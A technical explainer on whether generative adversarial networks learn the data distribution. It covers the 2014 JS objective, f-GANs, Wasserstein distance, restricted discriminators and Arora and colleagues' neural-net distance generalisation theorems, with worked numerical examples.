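# Do generative adversarial networks learn the data distribution, or only match it in neural-net distance?

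## What a GAN minimises, and the first claims that it learns the distribution, 2014 to 2016

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a machine-learning method for producing new samples that resemble a data set, such as new photographs of faces from a collection of face photographs. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the data set rather than the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to make this estimate more accurate and adjusting the generator's weights to make it less accurate.

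Suppose a GAN is trained on faces and training goes as well as it can, so that the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample, real or generated, and no change to its weights improves on that. This outcome is consistent with a generator that produces every kind of face in the same proportions as the data. It is also consistent with a generator that omits whole classes of face and matches the data only in the respects that a discriminator of this size can measure.

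The population distribution $P$ is the true distribution from which the training data come. Researchers have only a finite sample from $P$, and the empirical distribution puts equal weight on each point of that sample. The learned distribution $Q$ is the distribution of the generator's outputs. The densities of $P$ and $Q$ are $p$ and $q$. The question is how close $Q$ is to $P$, and in which measure of closeness.

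### The objective of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues set up training as a two-player game over a single quantity, which the discriminator $D$ maximises and the generator $G$ minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ is near 1 on real samples, and the second is high when $D$ is near 0 on generated ones. For a fixed generator, training $D$ is ordinary classifier training with two labels, real and generated.

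To find the best discriminator, hold the generator fixed and write the two averages as one integral, $\int p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,dx$. If $D$ may be any function at all, its value at one point puts no constraint on its value at another, so one can maximise the integrand separately at each $x$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Now put $D^*$ back into the objective. The result involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int p\log(p/q)\,dx$, a standard measure of how badly $Q$ stands in for $P$. With $M$ as the even mixture of $P$ and $Q$,

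$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|M) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.693 nats, when they do not overlap. (All logarithms here are natural.) This proves that a generator that minimises the objective against the best possible discriminator reproduces $P$ exactly, at which point $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere.

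The derivation assumes that the discriminator can be any function and that the averages over $P$ are exact, which would require unlimited data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, pointed out that neither assumption holds in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues had described their setting as one of infinite capacity. They also noted that optimising the discriminator to completion on a finite data set would cause overfitting, so their algorithm takes only a few discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) for each generator step.

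Goodfellow and colleagues' second result, on convergence, also assumes that training updates $Q$ directly in the space of densities, where the objective is convex, and that the discriminator stays optimal throughout. Real training updates network weights, and the objective is not convex in those. They conceded this and appealed to the good performance of neural networks in practice, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees".

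A two-point example illustrates the theorem. Let the data be uniform on two points, $a$ and $b$, and let the generator always output $a$. This is the simplest form of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in the data. At $a$ the data has probability 1/2 and the generator has probability 1, so the optimal discriminator outputs $\tfrac12/(\tfrac12+1)=1/3$. At $b$ it outputs 1, because the generator never produces $b$. The objective is $\tfrac12\log\tfrac13+\tfrac12\log 1+\log\tfrac23\approx-0.955$, which is 0.431 above its minimum of $-\log 4\approx-1.386$, and halving that gap gives $\mathrm{JS}\approx 0.216$. So a generator that misses half of the data has a JS less than a third of the maximum, $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If the generator moves a quarter of its weight to $b$, JS drops to about 0.034, and at an even split it is zero.

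KL behaves differently on the same pair. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite because $Q$ gives no probability to a point that occurs in the data. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, is only $\log 2$, because the generator produces only points that occur in the data. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) describes this asymmetry in general. The forward KL penalises a generator extremely heavily for missing part of the data and hardly at all for producing implausible samples, and the reverse KL does the opposite. Whether a generator is close to the data distribution therefore depends on the measure used.

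### The f-GAN family

JS and KL both belong to the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through their density ratio:

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\int f(r)\,q\,dx,\qquad r=\frac{p}{q},$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(u)=u\log u$ gives KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives reverse KL. For a GAN nobody can evaluate this integral directly, because the generator supplies samples and no formula for $q$.

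A way round that difficulty existed before GANs did. It uses the convex conjugate of $f$, defined as $f^*(t)=\sup_u\{ut-f(u)\}$. For any function $T$ on which the averages make sense,

$$D_f(P\|Q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f^*(T(x))].$$

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, proved this and used it to estimate divergences from samples of $P$ and $Q$. Samples are enough because the right-hand side contains only averages.

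The proof by Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, is short enough to give. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so $f(k)\ge f(u)+(k-u)f'(u)$ for any $k$ and $u$. Set $k=p(x)/q(x)$, let $u$ be any positive function of $x$, and integrate against $q$. The left side becomes $D_f(P\|Q)$ and the right side becomes the bound above with $T=f'(u)$. If $f$ is strictly convex, a tangent touches it only at $k=u$, so equality requires $u=p/q$. The best $T$ is thus

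$$T^*(x)=f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, turned the bound into a training loss. They made $T$ a neural network, the counterpart of the discriminator. Training raises the right-hand side by changing the weights of $T$ and lowers it by changing the weights of the generator. The 2014 objective is the special case $T=\log D$. The choice of $f$ fixes the value that the discriminator network should output at each point:

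| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Conjugate $f^*(t)$ | Discriminator's target $T^*(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $u\log u$ | $e^{t-1}$ | $1+\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $-1-\log(-t)$ | $-\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ |
| Twice JS | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ | $-\log(2-e^t)$ | $\log\frac{2p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$ |

Nowozin and colleagues label the last row JS, but the function gives twice the JS divergence, as Shen, Chen and Zhang (2022) label it in *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN*. Halving both $f$ and the target gives JS itself.

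In the two-point example, the density ratio is 1/2 at $a$ and infinite at $b$. The target for twice JS is $\log\tfrac23\approx-0.405$ at $a$ and $\log 2\approx 0.693$ at $b$, and substituting these into the bound gives 0.431, twice the 0.216 found before. For reverse KL, the targets are $-2$ and 0. For KL, the target at $b$ is infinite, and so is the divergence. All three targets rise with $p/q$, and Shen and colleagues observe that the discriminator losses can all take the same form, with the log density ratio as the common target.

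The choice of $f$ matters most when no setting of the generator can match the data. Nowozin and colleagues tested this by fitting a single Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, using a discriminator with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learned mean was 1.03 with KL and 1.56 with reverse KL. The problem is small enough for numerical integration, so they could also check the lower bound. The best achievable KL was 0.2831, and the training objective settled slightly below it at 0.2801. This is reassuring, but a one-dimensional problem is a very easy test.

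Nowozin and colleagues concluded from this analysis that, because JS is a proper divergence, a GAN can approximate the true distribution well given enough training samples and a rich enough model class. Goodfellow went further in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), writing that with a large enough model and infinite data, the equilibrium of the game recovers the data distribution exactly, and that GANs are "already known to be asymptotically consistent". He also cautioned that the discriminator can overfit or underfit like any classifier, because it estimates a density ratio by supervised learning, and that the convergence proof does not apply to updates of network weights.

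The claim is correct as stated, but "large enough" and "sufficient" come without numbers. Padala and Gujar (2018), in their survey of the theory, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, criticised the 2014 analysis for not estimating the capacity the two networks need and not giving a bound that relates the quality of the result to the number of training samples. If the required numbers were extremely large, the theorem would still be true, but we could conclude very little from it about any GAN that anyone has trained.

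### Wasserstein distance and the problem of overlap

Even with an ideal discriminator, JS is a flawed training signal because it depends on $P$ and $Q$ only through the ratio of their densities at each point. When the two distributions do not overlap, that ratio is zero or infinite wherever either has mass. The mixture $M$ then has half the density of $P$ at every real sample, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)=\log 2$, and the same holds for $Q$. JS therefore has the same value however far apart the distributions are.

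*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, January 2017) gave the standard illustration. Let $P$ be uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane and $Q$ uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. For every nonzero $\theta$, JS is $\log 2$ and KL is infinite in both directions, but at $\theta=0$ they all drop to zero. A generator whose only weight is $\theta$ would therefore get no gradient from JS at any nonzero $\theta$, however small.

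Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the distributions of real and generated images generally have negligible overlap. A generator usually takes noise of lower dimension than the data, so its outputs fill only a thin surface within the space of all images, and there is good evidence that natural images also lie close to such a surface. Two such surfaces typically cross in a set of zero probability, like two curves in a plane that meet at isolated points. Under conditions that make this precise, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that JS equals $\log 2$, that both KL divergences are infinite, and that some discriminator separates the two distributions perfectly with zero gradient almost everywhere on them. If the actual discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of that perfect one, in its values and gradients, the gradient reaching the generator under the 2014 loss is at most of order $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$,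 so training the discriminator better weakens the generator's signal.

They also trained a DCGAN, a convolutional GAN that was then a common baseline, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its samples looked remarkably good. The result is from 2017 and concerns one architecture, but it suggests that a discriminator that fails to separate real from generated samples during joint training may simply not have been trained to its optimum.

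The proposed remedy was to change the measure. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest difference in mean that any function in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ shows between two distributions:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h(x)]\big|.$$

Different classes $\mathcal{F}$ give different metrics. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions with values between $-1$ and 1, the IPM is the total variation distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that this is the only non-trivial f-divergence that is also an IPM. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the IPM over all 1-Lipschitz functions, which are functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. By a classical duality theorem, it also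 equals the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn $Q$ into $P$.

That second description explains why the distance does not saturate. For the shifted segments it is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly as the generator approaches the data. In the two-point example, half of the mass has to move from $a$ to $b$, so the distance is half the gap between them, whereas JS is 0.216 however far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

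Arjovsky and colleagues used the IPM form for training. Their discriminator, which they called a critic, outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability, and is trained to maximise the difference between its average output on real samples and its average output on generated samples. To keep the critic Lipschitz, they clipped every weight to the interval from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". They also ranked the measures by strength on compact spaces, such as images with bounded pixel values. If KL goes to zero then so does JS, and if JS goes to zero then so does the Wasserstein distance, but neither converse holds. A guarantee in Wasserstein distance is therefore useful but weaker than one in JS or KL.

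### When the discriminator is a network of fixed size

The identities so far, for JS, other f-divergences and Wasserstein distance, all take the maximum over an enormous class of functions, but a real discriminator is a network with a fixed architecture. Shannon lists three reasons why training a discriminator does not give the exact f-divergence: the ideal function may lie outside what the network can represent, gradient-based training may stop at a local optimum, and the network may overfit a finite sample. The first problem would remain even with perfect optimisation and infinite data.

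To describe what such a GAN minimises, replace "all functions" in the variational formula with the class $H$ that the network can represent:

$$D_{f,H}(P\|Q)=\sup_{T\in H}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T)]\big\}.$$

Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, call this the restricted f-divergence and note that every f-GAN with a neural-network discriminator minimises an objective of this kind. Sriperumbudur and colleagues wrote down the same expression in 2009, before GANs existed, and credited it to Reid and Williamson.

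$D_{f,H}$ is never negative, provided that $H$ contains the constant function $f'(1)$. It also never exceeds $D_f$, since the supremum now runs over fewer functions, so a large $D_{f,H}$ proves that $D_f$ is large too. But without further knowledge of $H$, $P$ and $Q$, a small $D_{f,H}$ is compatible with any larger value of $D_f$.

A small discriminator can fail to distinguish two distributions that do not overlap. In a variation on the two-point example, $a$ is at $-1$ and $b$ is at $+1$ on a line, and the generator always outputs 0, which never occurs in the data. JS is therefore at its maximum of $\log 2$, KL is infinite, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1. The discriminator is the smallest possible network, $D(x)=\sigma(wx+b_0)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ and $b_0$ are its two weights. Because $\log\sigma$ is concave, the average of its values at $b_0+w$ and $b_0-w$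 is never more than its value at $b_0$, so a nonzero $w$ cannot help. The best this network can do is $w=b_0=0$, which outputs 1/2 everywhere and gives the objective its floor value, $-\log 4$. This holds even with perfect optimisation and infinite data. If the network also receives $x^2$ as an input, it can separate the two distributions almost perfectly.

Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, showed more generally that when the discriminator is a linear combination of fixed features plus a constant, the distributions that minimise the f-GAN objective are exactly those whose feature averages equal the data's, whichever $f$ one picks. In the example the only feature is $x$, so any distribution with mean zero minimises the objective. A deeper network with a linear last layer amounts to a family of such discriminators,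 one for each setting of the earlier layers, so a minimiser must match many more averages. The population distribution is still a minimiser, but there may be others.

The same restriction applies to the Wasserstein GAN, whose critic is also a network of fixed size and so covers only some of the Lipschitz functions. Arora and colleagues named the resulting integral probability metric (IPM) neural-net distance. It is the largest difference between mean outputs on the two distributions that any discriminator network of a given size can produce.

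## The neural-net distance: Arora and colleagues' argument of 2017

By the end of GAN training the generator often "wins", meaning that the discriminator does little better than guess whether a sample is real. Arora and colleagues asked what one can conclude from this. A distribution over images in $d$ dimensions can have exponentially many separate peaks in $d$, too many for any data set to contain a sample from each. A generator might therefore win by reproducing the training images, or by doing well near them and badly everywhere else.

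### A definition of generalisation for GANs

In supervised learning, a model generalises if its accuracy on the training examples carries over to new examples from the same source. A GAN has no labels to predict, so Arora and colleagues needed another formulation. Write $\hat P$ for the empirical distribution of $m$ training samples from $P$. Under their Definition 1, a learned distribution $Q$ generalises under a distance $d(\cdot,\cdot)$ with error $\varepsilon$ if, with high probability,

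$$\big|\,d(P,Q)-d(\hat P,\hat Q)\,\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the empirical distribution of a polynomial number of samples from $Q$, which one draws after fixing $Q$.

The researcher wants $d(P,Q)$ to be small but can measure only $d(\hat P,\hat Q)$, because training uses samples. A polynomial number of samples is one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its dimension. An algorithm that needed exponentially many samples could not run on images.

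The definition compares the distance on the samples with the distance on the populations but doesn't limit either, so a very poor generator satisfies it if the two distances are equally large.

### The Gaussian example

Lemma 1 of the paper describes a simple distribution for which both JS and the Wasserstein distance violate this definition. Let $P$ be the Gaussian $N(0,\tfrac1d I)$ in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate has variance $1/d$, so the squared length of a random point averages 1, and in high dimension almost every point has length close to 1. Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution of $m$ samples. Then

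$$\mathrm{JS}(P,\hat P)=\log 2,\qquad W_1(P,\hat P)\ge 1.1 .$$

$P$ is continuous, so it gives probability zero to any finite set, whereas $\hat P$ puts all of its probability on $m$ points. The two distributions therefore do not overlap, and the JS divergence between them is at its maximum. This holds for any continuous distribution in any dimension. For example, the empirical distribution of a billion samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian is as far from that Gaussian in JS divergence as that of a single sample.

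The Wasserstein part does depend on dimension. To turn $P$ into $\hat P$, the mass at each point $y$ has to move to one of the sample points, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a fresh point $y$ to its nearest sample point. The difference between two independent points is Gaussian with expected squared length 2, so the distance between them is close to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and the probability that it falls below 1.2 shrinks exponentially in $d$. Adding up this probability over all $m$ sample points shows that a fresh point lies at least 1.2 from all of them with probability at least $1-m\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$, where $\Omega(d)$ stands for a quantity at least proportional to $d$. As long as $m$ is much smaller than an exponential in $d$, nearly all the mass moves at least 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

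For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. For a Gaussian in that many dimensions, a standard tail bound gives less than an $e^{-74}$ chance that a given sample point lies within 1.2 of a fresh point. Even with $10^{30}$ samples, fewer than one fresh point in a hundred would have a sample point that close. Real images vary in far fewer independent directions than this Gaussian, so the figure is not an estimate for photographs.

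The paper's proof allows any fixed set of sample points, which claims slightly too much. If every point lay at the origin, the average distance would be about 1 and the Wasserstein bound would fail. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, adds the qualification that the bound holds with high probability over the draw of the sample. Zhao presents the result under the heading "strong distances can mislead" and reads it as a warning about metrics, not about learning, because a polynomial number of samples from this Gaussian still gives accurate averages of many simple functions.

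### A perfect generator that looks bad and a memorising one that looks good

Suppose training has found the perfect generator, so $Q=P$ and the true distance is zero. An ideal discriminator compares $m$ real samples with $m$ generated ones. The two sets have no point in common, so the JS divergence between them is $\log2$. Arora and colleagues also proved that the Wasserstein distance between them is at least 1.1, with probability at least $1-m^2e^{-\Omega(d)}$. Either distance would therefore indicate that the generator has failed, and further training may move it away from the correct answer.

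A generator that always outputs the origin does better, because its Wasserstein distance to the training sample is the sample points' average distance from the origin, about 1. Minimising the exact Wasserstein distance to the sample would therefore favour a generator with no variety over one that reproduces $P$.

If the generator reproduces the training set, so that $Q=\hat P$, then with enough draws from $Q$ the sample $\hat Q$ is almost identical to $\hat P$. Both distances between the samples are close to zero, while the true distances are $\log 2$ and at least 1.1. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), gives a lemma for generators with ReLU activations. Such a generator can approximate the empirical distribution to any accuracy in Wasserstein distance, even with a single random number as input, if its squared width times its depth is at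 least of the order of the sample size and its width is at least $7d+1$.

Adding Gaussian noise to both sets of points does not remove the problem, even though both distributions then have densities that overlap everywhere. Arora and colleagues showed that JS still exceeds $\log 2-1/m$ when the noise has covariance $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{d}I$ and $\sigma$ is below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\log m}$. The noise turns each point into a small cloud, and clouds around points more than 1 apart hardly overlap.

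Researchers have since found a close parallel in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step and have no discriminator. A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density of the noised data. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that here too memorisation has a lower training loss than the correct answer, the true score. The score of the noised training sample minimises the loss, and a model that uses it only reproduces training points. At each noise level, the gap in loss between the two scores equals the Fisher divergence, their mean squared difference over the noised training sample. For data from a mixture of well-separated components, this gap is at least proportional to the dimension when the noise is small, and polynomially many samples do not close it.

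Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, worked out how many samples it takes for memorising the sample to become the same as learning the distribution, as measured by Wasserstein-2 distance. This measure averages squared distances instead of distances. If the number of samples is polynomial in the dimension $d$, the distance between a distribution and its sample stays above a positive constant in every dimension. With about $e^{d\log d}$ samples, it goes to zero as $d$ grows. For $d=3{,}072$, that number of samples has more than ten thousand digits.

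Diffusion models often produce new images, so the training loss alone does not determine whether they memorise. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesise that a trained model memorises when a model of the same size that stores part of the training set would have a lower training loss than the true denoiser. In their experiments on synthetic data, the switch to memorisation happened close to the predicted size. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* similarly argues that a network must grow with the number of samples to represent the memorising score, whereas a compact network can represent the true one. Both accounts explain the lack of memorisation by a limit on the network that produces the samples, while Arora and colleagues put the limit on the discriminator.

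### Restricting the discriminator

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of discriminators that a given architecture can represent as its $p$ weights vary, with outputs between 0 and 1. Let $\phi$ be a concave function, which Arora and colleagues call the measuring function. The payoff of a discriminator $D$ is

$$V_\phi(D)=\mathbb E_P[\phi(D)]+\mathbb E_Q[\phi(1-D)].$$

Arora and colleagues define $d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(P,Q)$ as the highest payoff that any discriminator in $\mathcal F$ can reach, minus $2\phi(\tfrac12)$, the payoff of a discriminator that always outputs 1/2. With $\phi(t)=\log t$ the payoff is the 2014 objective, and with $\phi(t)=t$ the result is the neural-net distance. This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different distributions, so strictly it is a pseudometric.

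Theorem 3.1 shows that this quantity generalises. It assumes that $\phi$ takes values in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$ and is $L_\phi$-Lipschitz, and that a small change in a discriminator's weights changes its output by at most $L$ times the size of the change. Then there is a universal constant $c$ such that if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$ over samples of size $m$ from each,

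$$\big|\,d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\hat P,\hat Q)-d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(P,Q)\,\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number of samples required depends on the number of weights in the discriminator, and the dimension $d$ of the data does not appear in the bound, whereas a small Wasserstein distance in the Gaussian example would require a number of samples exponential in $d$.

The proof starts with a single discriminator, fixed before the samples are drawn. Its values $\phi(D(x))$ lie in $[-\Delta,\Delta]$, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that its average over $m$ samples differs from the true average by more than $\varepsilon/4$ is at most $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/32\Delta^2)$. This is not enough for a GAN, because training fits the discriminator to the samples. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds for all of the infinitely many possible discriminators at once.

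To reduce the weight vectors to a finite number, Arora and colleagues scale them to lie in a ball of radius 1 and choose a finite set of them, called a net, so that every point in the ball is within $\varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ of a member. The net needs about $e^{p\log(LL_\phi p/\varepsilon)}$ members. The probability that any member has a bad average is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound). Although the net is exponentially large in $p$, each probability is exponentially small in $m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2$, so the sum is tiny once $m\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2$ exceeds $p\log(LL_\phi p/\varepsilon)$ by a constant factor. This condition gives the formula for $m$.

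Every other discriminator is close to some member of the net, and replacing it with that member changes the true average and the sample average by at most $\varepsilon/8$ each. The error for any discriminator is therefore at most $\varepsilon/4+\varepsilon/8+\varepsilon/8=\varepsilon/2$. The same bound holds for the samples from $Q$, so the error in the whole objective is at most $\varepsilon$. If the best discriminator on the populations has value $t$, it has value at least $t-\varepsilon$ on the samples, so the maximum on the samples is at least $t-\varepsilon$. Exchanging the roles of samples and populations gives the opposite inequality.

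The theorem assumes a fixed $Q$, but GAN training produces a new $Q$ at every step and reuses the same training data. Each new generator depends on that data, which seems to break the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs. Corollary 3.1 covers this case for a sequence of $K$ generators with $\log K\le p$ and $m$ as before. With high probability, the distance on the samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the population distance at all $K$ steps.

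The proof bounds the two terms of the objective separately. The real-data term does not involve the generator, so one application of the covering argument holds for all of training. The generated-data term uses fresh noise at each step, so a union bound over the $K$ steps is enough. With a million weights, $K$ could be as large as $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so the limit on the number of steps never matters in practice. However, the corollary assumes $m$ fresh generated samples at each step, while ordinary training uses a small batch.

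### The numbers

Set $c$, $\Delta$, $L$ and $L_\phi$ all to 1, and take a discriminator with $p=10^6$ weights and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The theorem then requires

$$m\approx\frac{10^6\times\ln(10^7)}{0.01}\approx1.6\times10^9$$

samples. The data sets in Arora and colleagues' own experiments were much smaller. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) have 60,000 images each, and CelebA (faces) has just over 200,000. The requirement is about 8,000 times the size of CelebA.

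These settings are also generous. Carrying the constant in Hoeffding's inequality through the proof raises the figure to about $2\times10^{10}$. The theorem does not apply directly to the logarithmic loss, because $\log t$ is unbounded near zero. Arora and colleagues note that practitioners often use $\log(\delta+(1-\delta)t)$ instead, which lies between $\log\delta$ and 0 and has Lipschitz constant $1/\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $c=L=1$, the requirement is about $4\times10^{10}$.

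For CelebA, the same formula guarantees an error of 0.1 only for discriminators with at most about 250 weights. For a million weights the guaranteed error would be more than 7, which is a trivial bound because the neural-net distance between two distributions is never more than 1. GAN losses may still generalise on such data, since the theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient in the worst case, and counting weights is a crude measure of what a network can fit. For the GANs of 2017, the theorem established that generalisation in neural-net distance is possible in principle with a number of samples that does not grow exponentially with the dimension, but it did not guarantee that any particular trained model generalises.

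### What a discriminator of fixed size cannot detect

The covering argument has a second consequence, which limits what a GAN can enforce. Apply it to $P$ and its own sample $\hat P$. For every discriminator in the class, the averages of $\phi(1-D)$ under $P$ and $\hat P$ differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Hence

$$\mathbb E_P[\phi(D)]+\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\phi(1-D)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\phi(D)+\phi(1-D)]+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\ \le\ 2\phi(\tfrac12)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

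The last step uses the concavity of $\phi$, which implies that the average of $\phi(D)$ and $\phi(1-D)$ is at most $\phi(\tfrac12)$. Subtracting $2\phi(\tfrac12)$ leaves $d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon/2$. Corollary 3.2 states this result with the looser bound $\varepsilon$. No discriminator with $p$ weights can distinguish $P$ from a distribution on only $p/\varepsilon^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors.

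In the Gaussian example, if $m$ meets the bound but is far below an exponential in $d$, then $P$ and $\hat P$ have the largest possible JS divergence, a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1, and a neural-net distance below $\varepsilon$.

More data does not help, because the proof allows the discriminator any number of samples from $P$ and limits only its number of weights. Once the training set has reached the size in Theorem 3.1, enlarging it can change the value of the training objective only by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. The generator also does not have to copy its training set. The $m$ points may be fresh draws from $P$ that share no image with the training data, so comparing each generated image with its nearest neighbour in the training set would find nothing wrong.

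How worrying this is depends on the size of the support, the set of points the generator can produce. With the settings above, the corollary gives a support of $1.6\times10^9$ images, and a generator with that many distinct outputs would seem varied to anyone who used it. The corollary proves that the discriminator cannot force the support to be larger than this. A much smaller support would probably also pass, because the bound is loose. It took experiments, which began in 2017, to settle how diverse real GANs are.

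Arora and colleagues also used the covering argument to explain why the generator can win. Suppose the generator's weights can be set to put its output arbitrarily close to any point $x$. A mixture that draws $x$ from $P$ and then runs the generator for that $x$ reproduces $P$ almost exactly, so it defeats every discriminator, but it has infinitely many components. Theorem 4.2 shows that a mixture of $T$ generators is enough, where $T$ has the same form as the sample size above, with one more Lipschitz constant inside the logarithm. Together with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, this mixture is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. Theorem 4.3 combines the mixture into one network, which runs the noise through all $T$ generators and uses one extra random number to switch off all but one. That network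 needs on the order of $p^2\log p/\varepsilon^2$ weights, or about $10^{15}$ with the numbers above. The construction makes no assumption about $P$. A mixture of generators that each produce nearly a single point can satisfy the theorem. This is the low-diversity distribution of Corollary 3.2, so a win for the generator is weak evidence that it has learned $P$.

### Loss generalisation and distribution learning

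A GAN has loss generalisation if its training loss on the samples is close to the same loss on the population distributions. It has achieved distribution learning if $Q$ is close to $P$ in a standard distance or divergence. Definition 1 concerns only loss generalisation. The table gives the distance on the populations, then on the samples, for three learned distributions, using the Gaussian $P$ and a sample size that satisfies both Theorem 3.1 and Lemma 1.

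| Learned distribution $Q$ | JS | Wasserstein-1 | Neural-net distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $P$ | 0; $\log2$ | 0; at least 1.1 | 0; at most $\varepsilon$ |
| The training sample | $\log2$; about 0 | at least 1.1; about 0 | at most $\varepsilon$; about 0 |
| Always the origin | $\log2$; $\log2$ | about 1; about 1 | equal to within $\varepsilon$ |

A generator that always outputs the origin satisfies Definition 1 under all three measures but has learned almost nothing. The perfect generator has learned the distribution, but its loss generalises only in neural-net distance. For a generator that copies the training sample, the neural-net distance is small both between the samples and between the populations, but the JS and Wasserstein distances to $P$ are large. So a small training loss that generalises well implies a small neural-net distance to $P$. Any stronger conclusion requires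 an assumption about the discriminators, the generators or $P$.

*A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the two nested optimisation problems in a GAN. The paper, which covers generative models based on optimal transport (the theory behind the Wasserstein distance), classifies the bound of Arora and colleagues as a bound on the inner problem of estimating a distance from samples for a given generator. Other work bounds the error of the outer problem of picking the generator that minimises the estimated distance.

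The step from the inner to the outer problem is short when both use neural-net distance. Suppose the averages over $Q$ are exact, and let $Q^*$ minimise the neural-net distance to $\hat P$. The sampling error in $\hat P$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every discriminator and every $Q$. Replacing $\hat P$ by $P$ therefore changes the distance to any $Q$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the neural-net distance from $P$ to $Q^*$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the generator class allows. The outer problem is harder when a stronger distance is used to evaluate the result. Jiao and colleagues allow for this in their notation by using one class of functions to train the generator and another, possibly different, class to evaluate the learned distribution.

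Lemma 1 applies to the empirical distribution $\hat P$, which has no density, so it does not rule out distribution learning. A generator restricted to smooth densities may still approach $P$ in JS divergence as the sample grows.

Arora and colleagues suggested that a small neural-net distance might be enough for some purposes. If the human visual system behaves like a network of moderate size, then a small distance would in principle make generated images look realistic to people, even if the GAN has not learned the true distribution. This is a reasonable argument about how single images look, though it assumes something about vision that they did not test. It is a much weaker argument about variety. Someone who looks at a few dozen generated faces cannot tell that a rare kind of face never appears, and any use that depends on how often each kind occurs needs $Q$ to be close to $P$ in a stronger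 sense.

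## Tests of diversity in trained GANs, from 2017

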